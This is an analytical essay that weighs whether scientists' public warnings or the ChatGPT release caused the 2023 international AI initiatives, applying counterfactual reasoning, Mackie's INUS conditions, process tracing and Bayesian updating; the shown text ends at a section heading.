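# Did scientists' warnings or ChatGPT cause the international AI initiatives of 2023?

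## What happened in 2023, and who credits what?

In 2023 governments launched several international initiatives on artificial intelligence (AI). In May the leaders of the G7 countries met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to open talks on generative AI, which produces text and images on request. In November the United Kingdom hosted a global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Between those meetings the White House obtained safety promises from seven American companies and worked on an executive order on AI. The United Nations set up an advisory body on AI the same year, and European Union lawmakers negotiated rules in the AI Act for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

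All of this came after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that quickly found a mass audience. Most of it also came after a series of public warnings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems (the pause letter). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit focused on AI risks, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement).

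The chief organiser of the pause letter has claimed some of the credit for what governments did next. Other observers credit ChatGPT itself, the AI companies, or plans that officials already had. The disagreement matters to researchers deciding whether to write another public letter or spend their effort elsewhere, because they have less reason to write one if governments would have acted in 2023 anyway.

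| Date | Event | Place in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Candidate cause |
| January 2023 | The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk | Earlier plan |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model | Candidate cause |
| 29 March 2023 | The pause letter becomes public | Candidate cause |
| 29–30 April 2023 | G7 digital ministers meet and discuss AI governance | Earlier plan |
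| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton announces that he has left Google | Candidate cause |
| 16 May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asks the US Senate for new rules | Company contact |
| 20 May 2023 | G7 leaders create the Hiroshima AI Process | Outcome |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Candidate cause |
| 7 June 2023 | The UK announces its summit | Outcome |
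| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | Outcome |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders welcome a code of conduct for AI developers; President Biden signs his executive order | Outcome |
| 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU meet at Bletchley Park | Outcome |
| In the course of 2023 | The UN sets up its advisory body; EU lawmakers negotiate the general-purpose AI rules | Outcome |

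### What the warnings asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance.

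The letter also proposed policies for governments, but press coverage tended to focus on the six-month halt. The signatories wanted dedicated AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and watermarks to tell real material from synthetic. They also wanted auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption they expected. They did not ask for a summit, a treaty or a new international body.

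Enforcing a halt would have required a definition of "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published by the Future of Life Institute on 31 March 2023, suggested a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model. According to the FAQs, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused organisations and with experts such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

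The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures, but that total is a poor measure of expert opinion because somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release, people added false names, and the institute afterwards vouched only for the names at the top of the list. The institute gives the publication date as 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March.

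Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He had done much of the groundwork on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT, and was working for Google at the time. On 1 May he announced that he had left. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He worried about fake images and text that people could not tell from the real thing, about jobs, and about "bad actors". He also no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. He advised scientists not to develop AI further until they understood whether they could control it, which was close to the pause letter's proposal, but he did not issue a programme or gather signatures.

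Four weeks later, Hinton was listed first among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In 22 words, they declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not propose any measures or say who should act. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, defended the brevity to a Fortune columnist, saying that a longer text can bury the core message and that people object to small details (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

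A wider group could sign a sentence of that kind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, as did specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology and a former president of Estonia. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the problem of false names. Nobody in Meta's leadership signed, and Meyer noted that Musk and Wozniak had not signed either. Bengio and Russell signed both texts, but Altman signed only the second, having complained that the first lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

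The signatories of the pause letter asked a small number of companies to do something specific, and the companies clearly did not do it. The signatories of the extinction statement asked for the subject to be given priority. Almost any government activity on AI might count as that, so it is easy to credit the statement with influence but hard to test whether it had any.

### What governments produced

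No government imposed a pause. In their Hiroshima communiqué, the G7 leaders suggested that their ministers discuss governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use (Cabinet Office of Japan, *Ｇ７広島サミット*, 2023). By the end of October the ministers had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct, and the leaders called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to the code (G7, 2023).

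The American promises were voluntary as well. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to security testing before release, to sharing information about risks and to spending on cybersecurity, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the Washington privacy group EPIC. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) added that some of the commitments included third-party oversight. But Biden's executive order in October required developers to share safety results with the government.

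At Bletchley Park, participants including China and the United States agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It acknowledges the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and covers both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control". The participants resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of such risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. The declaration does not contain the words "extinction", "pause" or "moratorium".

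These texts resemble the warnings to different degrees. The Bletchley declaration comes closest, since it treats loss of control over advanced systems as a matter for international cooperation, which is roughly what the signatories of the extinction statement had wanted. The Hiroshima agenda of copyright and disinformation looks more like a response to a product people were already using. The companies' promises on testing and outside oversight overlap with the pause letter's demand for audits, though many people outside the institute had been asking for audits too. Resemblance is weak evidence of influence because officials could have found the same idea in several places.

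### Who credits what

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is the best-known advocate of the view that the warnings caused the initiatives. In September 2023 he told The Guardian (2023) that the letter had "had more impact than I thought it would". The newspaper reported that he pointed to a political awakening, including US Senate hearings with technology executives and Britain's decision to convene a summit.

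In a longer interview published the same week, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark described how he thinks the letter influenced politicians. He said many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". In his account, the letter made the worry respectable, politicians then felt comfortable asking questions, and Senate hearings followed. He said that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main aim had been to legitimise the conversation. The Center for AI Safety gave a similar purpose for its one-sentence statement, which was to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show experts who shared the concern how many others did.

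Tegmark claimed less about the summit than later retellings suggest. In both outlets' direct quotations, he credits the letter with changing what people could say, with politicians' questions and with the Senate hearings. The link to the British summit comes from The Guardian's paraphrase. He described the summit to Albergotti as the next opportunity for policymakers to act. He also had an interest in the letter's success, since it was his own project, and he was speaking six months after its release, when its central demand had plainly failed.

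His institute, the Future of Life Institute, made a broader claim that week. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), its staff wrote that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed what had happened "since then": a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing public concern. The list places these events after the letter but gives no evidence that the letter caused them. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, said on the same page that the six months had brought talk and photo opportunities but "not enough action". Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* was harsher and compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. Both criticisms concern the failure to pause AI development, and the letter could still have influenced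 governments without stopping the companies.

A rival view is that the credit belongs to the ChatGPT shock, the jump in public, media and official attention after the chatbot's release and again after GPT-4. This view has no single champion comparable to Tegmark. Its best support is the communiqué in which the G7 leaders said they were starting the Hiroshima process because generative AI was "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors". They mentioned no letter or scientist, though official communiqués leave a great deal out, and the leaders may have read the pause letter without wishing to cite it. The follow-up work was also about generative AI. For the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the organisation, which studies policy and is made up of mostly rich countries, sent G7 governments a questionnaire about the technology's opportunities and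 challenges.

Critics of the industry emphasize the companies' role. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Meyer thought the statement's lack of detail had helped attract executives such as Altman, because the statement played up the power of their technology without committing them to anything. The linguist Emily Bender objected that talk of extinction distracted from harms that companies were already causing.

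This criticism does not fully explain what moved governments. Meyer and Bender were writing about why executives signed and what the statement distracted people from. Even if executives signed out of self-interest, that does not show that lobbying produced a summit. The case for company influence needs evidence that companies had access to governments, and there is some. The British prime minister met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, shortly before he announced his summit. Tegmark, however, thinks the industry worked against regulation, and told Albergotti that technology lobbyists used fear of China to derail it.

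People who stress plans already in motion point to the dates of earlier government work. EPIC's staff placed the July commitments two months after an earlier set of White House measures and six months after NIST's risk framework, and presented them as a continuation of what the administration was already doing. The G7's digital ministers took a similar view. In a September 2023 statement, they described their work on advanced AI as building on their own meeting of 29–30 April, three weeks before Hiroshima (G7, 2023). The Future of Life Institute also supplied some evidence for this view. It mentioned in its FAQ of 31 March that it had already supported the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and a proposed EU directive on liability, so all of these existed before the letter could have had any effect.

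Existing plans can explain why officials had a meeting scheduled or a draft ready. They do not explain why heads of government took over a subject that digital ministers had been handling, or why the British meeting concentrated on the most advanced models. The April meeting also took place a month after the pause letter and five months after ChatGPT, so both may have influenced the discussion, even if the ministers had fixed the date long before.

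The UK government cited five considerations when it announced its AI summit, but did not say which of them were necessary to the decision. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 7 June, lists the speed of AI development, the previous week's warning from "dozens of leading experts", the prime minister's talks with G7 leaders, his meeting with the three company chiefs, and recent discussions at the OECD and at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. Many observers would prefer to say that the causes of the 2023 initiatives worked only in combination, and the announcement reads that way, but press releases are written to please several audiences.

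UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, offers a small example of how causes might combine. According to the Future of Life Institute's FAQ, UNESCO used the pause letter within days of its release to press member states to move faster on the agency's existing AI ethics principles. If that account is right, the letter gave officials a new argument for a plan they already had.

"Combination" can also describe two different situations. In the first, both causes were necessary. Without ChatGPT, nobody would have listened to the scientists, and without the scientists, ChatGPT would have led to talks about copyright and little else. Each is then a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. In the second situation, either ChatGPT or the warnings alone would have been enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. Tegmark's claim holds up well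 in the first situation. In the second, the letter may have contributed, but governments would have acted without it.

### What the dates can and cannot settle

ChatGPT was released exactly six months before the extinction statement, and all the candidate causes fall within that span. The British announcement came ten weeks after the pause letter and eight days after the extinction statement. The companies' commitments, the executive order and the meeting at Bletchley Park came later. Each of these outcomes followed every proposed cause, as all four explanations would predict, so the order of events alone does not favor any of them.

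G7 leaders created the Hiroshima process ten days before the extinction statement appeared, so the statement cannot have caused its creation. It could still have affected the principles and the code of conduct that ministers worked on until October. The pause letter and Hinton's departure came before the process and may have influenced it, but so may Altman's Senate testimony. He testified four days before the G7's decision, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported both events in the same story.

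Public dates can also mislead, because governments decide before they announce. On the day of the companies' commitments in July, the White House stated in *Biden Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that the administration was already developing an executive order, more than three months before Biden signed it. Similarly, Britain announced its summit eight days after the extinction statement but may have decided to hold it before the statement, since an international summit takes time to prepare.

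The scientists' warnings were also partly an effect of advances in AI. The pause letter's signatories set their threshold at GPT-4 and cited OpenAI's technical report on the model. Tegmark told Albergotti that AI had advanced much faster than many experts expected, and gave GPT-4 as his example. Hinton changed his mind about timing after seeing how far the systems had improved in five years. The warnings may therefore be what causal analysts call a mediator, an event that passes on the effect of an earlier one. Without GPT-4 there would probably have been no pause letter, at least not in March 2023 and not in that form. Even so, governments might have reacted to GPT-4 more slowly, or with a different agenda, if no scientist had spoken.

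## What would show that a warning caused a government to act?

The timing of events in 2023 fits every explanation of the international AI initiatives. Choosing between these explanations requires specifying what the warnings might have caused, then working out what governments' records should contain if the warnings did cause it.

### Four questions in place of one

"Why did Britain hold an AI summit?" is an incomplete question. The political scientist Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that anyone who explains why an event occurred is also explaining why it occurred rather than something else. A historian may explain why Germany became a fascist dictatorship between the wars rather than a liberal democracy like England, or rather than a social democracy like Sweden, and the two explanations need not be the same. With the summit, someone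 may want to know why Britain held one at all, why in 2023, why for heads of government, or why about the most advanced AI systems. A claim that "the warnings caused the summit" could answer any of these:

- Existence: would there have been any such initiative within the next year or two?
- Date: would it have come when it did?
- Political level: would heads of government have taken it up, or would they have left it to ministers and officials?
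- Subject matter: would it have dealt with the same risks?

A warning can change what an initiative covers even if the initiative would have happened anyway. Suppose British officials were already planning an international meeting on AI in the spring, and the extinction statement led them to drop sessions on jobs and concentrate on loss of control. The statement would not have caused the meeting, but it would have had an arguably important effect on it. A warning could also bring a meeting forward by six months without changing its agenda.

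In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, the political scientist Levy (2015) asks for this kind of precision in debates about the First World War. The claim that there would have been no war without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand may mean no local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and it may cover only that summer or the next several years. The supposed cause must be specified too. The assassin could have missed, he could have killed only the archduke's wife, or there could have been no attempt at all, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to each. "Without the warnings" is just as vague. It could mean that the Center for AI Safety never published its one-sentence statement, that Geoffrey Hinton stayed at Google, or that no prominent scientist spoke up all spring. Removing one text might have changed nothing, even if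 silence from all the scientists would have changed a great deal.

An outcome can be defined too narrowly. If it is "a declaration with exactly these words", then the civil servant who typed the draft also made a difference to it. A claim about subject matter is only interesting if it concerns a difference people would care about, such as whether governments discussed loss of control at all.

### Necessary causes and contributing causes

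The usual test of causation is the but-for test. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a set of university lecture notes, the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered this test central to our ordinary idea of a cause.

On its own, the counterfactual test would count too many things as causes. Fearon discusses Pascal's remark that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and Western history would have gone differently. By this test, her nose could be a cause of the First World War, which few people would accept. One remedy Fearon considers is to ask whether the event also made this particular outcome much more likely than the many others that could have followed. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 would fail that stricter test as a cause of the Bletchley summit, even though the summit might not have happened without it. The pause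 letter is a better candidate, since its signatories were at least addressing governments.

The but-for test also misses some causes. If the ChatGPT shock and the warnings were each enough to produce the initiative, neither would pass the test, because the other would have produced it anyway. The test would then lead to the false conclusion that the initiative had no cause.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, rejected the idea that a cause has to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. He proposed instead that a cause is typically an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains this with a house fire. A short circuit, oxygen and the absence of a sprinkler system are together enough to burn the house down. The short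 circuit alone is not enough, but without it the rest of the set would not start a fire. The set as a whole is not necessary either, because an arsonist with petrol would also do. In symbols, if C₁ and C₂ together are enough for E, and D is enough by itself, then

(C₁ and C₂) or D ↔ E

and C₁ is an INUS condition of E.

Two sets of conditions might each have been sufficient for the British summit. Both include a popular chatbot and a prime minister interested in AI. The first also includes a public warning by eminent scientists, and the second includes company chiefs asking the prime minister for international rules. The warning can count as a cause because the first set would not be sufficient without it. But if both sets were complete by June 2023, the warning was not a but-for cause, because the second set would have been sufficient. On these assumptions, there would have been no summit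 without the chatbot.

Mackie also thought that people hold some conditions fixed as background, which he called the causal field. If the field includes a person's birth, that birth cannot be a cause of the person's death. Part of the disagreement about 2023 may come from people choosing different backgrounds. A scientist deciding in May 2023 whether to sign a statement could take ChatGPT for granted and ask what a signature would add. A historian comparing 2023 with 2021 would treat ChatGPT as the most obvious change.

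In a related case, called preemption, one cause produces an outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced later. Suppose the extinction statement persuaded the prime minister in early June, and the company chiefs would otherwise have persuaded him in July. The statement then caused the summit, even though there would have been a summit without it. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *Mackie Remixed* (2007), argues that Mackie's account handles such cases best. It also helps to separate whether the summit happened from when it happened, since the statement would still be a but-for cause of the date.

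Historians giving out credit may be satisfied with an INUS condition. People deciding whether to organise another letter have more use for the but-for test, because they want to know what would be lost if they did not bother. As nobody can be certain about this, the sensible question is how probable it is that the warning was necessary. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define this probability of necessity, PN, as

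PN = P(Yₓ′ = false | X = true, Y = true)

Here X stands for the warning, Y for the initiative, and Yₓ′ for the value Y would have taken had there been no warning. PN is the probability that the initiative would not have happened without the warning, given that both happened. It is 1 if the warning was certainly a but-for cause and 0 if the initiative would certainly have happened anyway.

Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that a warning would have produced an initiative in a case where neither occurred. This can differ from the probability of necessity (PN). If governments were going to act in 2023 whatever scientists did, PN for that year is low, but a warning in a quieter year might still cause a government to act.

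### The warnings as an effect of ChatGPT

ChatGPT and GPT-4 influenced governments partly by contributing to the warnings, so ChatGPT and the warnings are not competing explanations. The products also influenced governments directly, since officials used them and read about them in the press, and political scientists who study agenda-setting have theories of how such attention turns into policy. A third route ran through the AI companies, whose chiefs became more interesting to politicians once their products were famous. Some of those chiefs signed the extinction statement, so the companies contributed to that warning too. Plans that officials made before November 2022 were a separate influence on governments.

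In this diagram, the warnings mediate part of ChatGPT's influence. ChatGPT's total effect includes everything that reached governments by any route. Its direct effect here is what would have remained if the scientists had kept quiet. The effect of the warnings is whatever passed along the last arrow, from the warnings to governments. If GPT-4 provoked the pause letter and the letter alarmed a minister, both contributed to what she did next. Scientists keep their share of the credit even when a product prompted them to speak, because, as Fearon points out, a factor can help explain an outcome even if other factors explain that factor.

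Suppose governments launch a major AI initiative in 20% of years with neither a leap in AI nor warnings about it, 50% of years with a leap but no warnings, and 60% of years with both. The total effect of a leap, including the warnings it provokes, is then 40 percentage points, of which 30 are direct and 10 come through the warnings. In this example, someone who credits ChatGPT with 40 points and someone who credits the warnings with 10 are both right, because the 40 includes the 10.

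A comparison between years could also easily mislead. In the invented numbers, initiatives are three times as common in years with warnings (60%) as in quiet years (20%). Tian and Pearl prove that when nothing influences both the supposed cause and the effect, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two rates. Courts have often used an RR above 2 as a standard for legal responsibility, because PN then exceeds one half. With an RR of 3, the warnings would seem to have been necessary in at least two thirds of cases.

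But a leap in AI influences both the scientists and the governments, so the condition does not hold. A fair comparison uses only years with a leap, and compares those with warnings to those without. The rates in those years are 60% and 50%, so RR is 1.2 and the formula gives one sixth. If warnings sometimes discourage a government from acting, one sixth is only a minimum. Nobody can calculate the real figure this way, because 2023 is a single case.

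Mackie struggled with this problem himself. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Bertrand Russell, factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock every day, and workers in London then leave for home. Under a suitably complicated set of conditions, the Manchester hooters even count as an INUS condition of the Londoners' going home, but both events happen because it is five o'clock. In the same way, GPT-4 could have provoked both a letter and a later summit without the letter causing the summit. Mackie's approximate answer was to ask whether someone could have prevented the second event by preventing the first. Silencing the hooters in Manchester would not keep anyone in London at work. The equivalent question here is what governments would have done in 2023 if the scientists had not published their warnings.

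### How to imagine 2023 without the warnings

Some historians regard counterfactual questions as parlour games, and people do tend to invent alternative histories that suit them, which Levy calls "counterfactuals of convenience". To guard against these, he sets out eight criteria that build on rules the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed in 1996. He asks for clear causes and outcomes, and for the imagined change to be as small as possible, which Tetlock and Belkin call the minimal rewrite of history.

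To test whether a warning caused a government to act, it is better to imagine that the warning was not published that spring than that the scientists were not worried. A decision by the Center for AI Safety to postpone its statement until the autumn would have required little else to be different, as organisers often miss deadlines. Much more would have had to be different for no leading AI scientist to be worried. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio would have needed different beliefs, and so perhaps would the company chiefs who signed alongside them, who would then have told prime ministers different things.

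The imagined change also has to be consistent with everything that stays the same. Fearon takes this requirement, called cotenability, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Levy illustrates it with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who tried to measure what railways had contributed to American growth by imagining the country without them. Fogel supposed that cars might have developed earlier instead. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology for cars would also have had the technology for railways. Similarly, an imagined 2023 without GPT-4 can't include the pause letter as it was written, because the signatories defined the halt they wanted by reference to GPT-4. Fearon expects small causes, such as single decisions, to meet the requirement more easily than large ones. If he is right, it is easier to work out what would have happened without the extinction statement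 than without ChatGPT.

An analyst who imagines events without a warning has to keep everything else that was already under way when it appeared. For the extinction statement, this includes the Hiroshima process, the prime minister's meeting with the three company chiefs, any draft plans in Whitehall, and the public debate that the pause letter had started two months earlier. Removing these along with the statement will exaggerate the statement's effect.

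The analyst then has to explain how events would have unfolded without the warning. Anyone who claims that there would have been no summit without the statement has to say who would have decided against it and why. Levy praises a study by Frank Harvey of whether the United States would have invaded Iraq if Al Gore had won the 2000 election. Harvey examined the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence, and public opinion, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Other scholars dispute this, but they can argue from evidence about real people. For the British summit, the equivalent evidence would be what the prime minister's advisers were recommending in May 2023. Levy also reports the historian Niall Ferguson's suggestion that only options people considered at the time should count, so a paper from that month setting out the case against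 a summit would be valuable.

It is easier to show that a warning caused a government to act when fewer events separate the two. The British announcement came eight days after the extinction statement, which left little time for other events to intervene. Claims that the statement shaped policy a year later are harder to support because many more decisions came in between.

If one warning had not appeared, another might have had the same effect. The Vietcong's attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often cited as a cause of the escalation in Vietnam, but McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would have come along shortly. Similarly, if the pause letter had never appeared, Hinton could still have left Google in May and the Center for AI Safety could still have gathered its signatures.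 This weakens the claim that any single text was necessary, but not the claim that governments needed to hear from scientists in some form.

Levy's last criterion is to compare rival alternatives. Without the statement, the prime minister might have announced the same summit on 7 June because he had already decided to hold it. He might instead have announced a research partnership and left international talks to the G7, or announced a summit on AI and the economy. An analyst who considers only the research partnership will conclude that the statement mattered.

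### What to look for in the records

Officials would have written and said different things at the time under each of the imagined histories. Checking for those differences within a single case is called process tracing, which Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Collier insists on careful description before any causal argument, so a researcher should first establish a government's position at several moments. For Britain, these might be 28 March, before the pause letter attracted attention; 29 May, the day before the extinction statement; and 7 June.

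He gives the example of Nina Tannenwald, who argues that the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945 because public horror at the first bombings grew into a taboo that later constrained policymakers. To support this, she had to show that the horror was real, how widespread it was, and that it amounted to a taboo. Max Tegmark's claim that the pause letter made worry about AI respectable needs similar support. Someone would have to show that politicians had been keeping quiet about their worries before the letter, that they spoke more freely afterwards, and that this affected their decisions.

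Evidence differs in how much it can prove. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, distinguished four kinds of test. Collier sorts them by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting a hypothesis. The table applies the tests to the hypothesis that Britain would not have held its summit without the extinction statement.

| Test | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails | What the evidence might be |
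|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slightly weaker | The prime minister quotes the statement, as Rishi Sunak did in a speech in October 2023 |
| Hoop | It survives, without confirmation | It is eliminated | The government had not yet decided on a summit when the statement appeared |
| Smoking gun | It is confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A note from early June records that the prime minister turned down a summit in May and now wants one because of the statement |
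| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed and its rivals are eliminated | It is eliminated | A complete file of decision papers gives the statement, and nothing else new, as the reason for a reversal |

Most of the public evidence about 2023 is of the first kind, because a politician who wants to justify a decision will quote famous scientists whether or not they influenced him. Hoop tests are useful because they need only a reliable date. The claim that the extinction statement created the Hiroshima process fails a hoop test, since the G7 leaders acted ten days before the statement appeared. Smoking-gun evidence is usually in internal papers, which governments tend to keep closed for years.

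Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid. The same document may be a hoop test for one researcher and a straw in the wind for another, depending on what they already know and how they phrase the hypothesis. A British planning paper from April would nearly rule out the claim that the summit happened because of the extinction statement, but it would barely weaken the claim that the statement changed the agenda.

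In a 2019 addendum, Collier also accepts Sherry Zaks's criticism that rival explanations can both be true. Evidence for one is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other. For example, an email showing that ChatGPT impressed a minister in January would be evidence against the influence of the warnings only if it also showed that the minister needed no further persuading.

Failing to find evidence of a warning's influence is strong evidence against that influence when the search would have found it. *Process tracing briefing*, from the British higher education research centre TASO, borrows an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. If you feel in your pocket for change and find none, you have good reason to think there is none there. The absence of any scientist's name from the G7 communiqué is only weak evidence that scientists' warnings had no influence.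 If the full file on the British decision became public and nobody in it mentioned the extinction statement, that would be nearly as strong as the evidence in the pocket example.

TASO adds that the more a hypothesis changes after contrary evidence, the more important it is to derive new predictions from the revised version and test them. The pause letter did not produce a pause, and its defenders now justify it by its effect on public debate. Tegmark may well have had that aim all along, but the claim that the letter had this effect still needs its own tests. One prediction is that members of parliaments who had never spoken about extreme risks began to do so in April 2023, and that some mentioned the letter.

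### A worked example

Van Evera's tests sort evidence into strong and weak, but a researcher often has several pieces of evidence that point in different directions. Bayes' rule can combine them. For each piece, the researcher estimates how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true and how probable if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The researcher then multiplies the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio to get the new odds.

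The numbers in this example are illustrative. The hypothesis is that without the extinction statement, there would have been no summit at all. The starting odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

A leader then quotes the statement in a speech about the summit. If the statement had been decisive, he would very likely mention it, with a probability of perhaps 0.9. If he would have held the summit anyway, he might still quote it because the signatories lend his decision authority, and that probability could be 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds that the statement was decisive rise from 1:3 (25%) to 1:2 (33%). The quotation therefore raises the probability by about eight percentage points, although campaigners might present it as proof.

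Later, a planning memo for the summit turns up, dated before the statement. If the summit was coming in any case, somebody had probably started planning by then, but the memo might not have survived or become public, so a probability of 0.5 for finding one seems reasonable. If the summit depended on the statement, such a memo would be surprising but possible, since officials draft many plans that their ministers never approve, and the statement could have led ministers to approve one of these. A probability of 0.05 allows for that. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so the odds that the summit depended on the statement fall from 1:2 to 1:20, a probability of about 5%.

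| | Probability if the statement was a but-for cause | Probability if it was not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| A leader quotes the statement | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| A planning memo predates the statement | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 to 20 | about 5% |

The result depends on whether the two discoveries are independent, not on their order. If the leader quotes the statement again a week later, the second speech adds almost no evidence, because politicians tend to repeat good lines. Counting ten such speeches as separate evidence would multiply the odds by more than 57 and wrongly make it seem nearly certain that the warning caused the government to act.

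The 5% applies only to the summit's existence. If the memo proposed sessions on jobs and copyright, but leaders at the summit talked mainly about catastrophic risks, the memo would be evidence that something had changed the subject in between. The extinction statement would be one possible cause, and the researcher would need a separate calculation for that possibility.

### Are the numbers just opinions?

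Nobody measured any of these probabilities, and with a single case there is no table of past summits to check them against. A difference between 33% and 36% therefore means nothing, and results should be reported in broad ranges.

The objection is less damaging than it looks, because we can check how much the answer depends on the guesses. After the same two pieces of evidence, someone who starts out 75% confident that the statement was necessary ends at about 31%, and a sceptic who starts at 10% ends below 2%. They still disagree, but the memo has cut the odds tenfold for both of them, and the first person can no longer say that the statement was probably necessary. If the memo had a probability of 0.2 under the hypothesis rather than 0.05, the person who began at 25% would end at 17%. No reasonable estimate makes an early planning memo evidence for the claim that there would have been no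 summit without the statement.

A historian who writes that a letter "clearly helped bring about" a summit has implicitly estimated how likely the summit was without the letter, but readers cannot tell what the estimate was or which part of it to dispute. When the numbers are explicit, a critic can argue that politicians quote scientists less readily than 0.6 implies, and both sides can check how often politicians do it.

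Bias is a more serious worry than imprecision. Levy cites psychological research showing that people judge an outcome to have been more likely once they know it happened. People looking back at 2023 may therefore think governments were bound to act, and underrate the effect of the warnings. The organisers of the warnings are tempted to overrate it. According to Levy, working through alternative histories partly overcomes the hindsight effect. A researcher can guard against both biases by writing down the likelihoods before opening the files and learning which side they support.

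## What had governments already planned before ChatGPT?

Several governments had been working on AI policy for years when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Neither ChatGPT nor the scientists' warnings can explain what those governments had already decided by then. If most of the 2023 initiatives were already planned, the warnings could have caused few of them.

Plans don't reliably predict what governments will do, because ministers miss deadlines and lose office, and negotiations stall. The useful baseline is what would probably have happened in 2023, including delays, if governments had carried on as they were.

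### Principles, draft laws and a treaty

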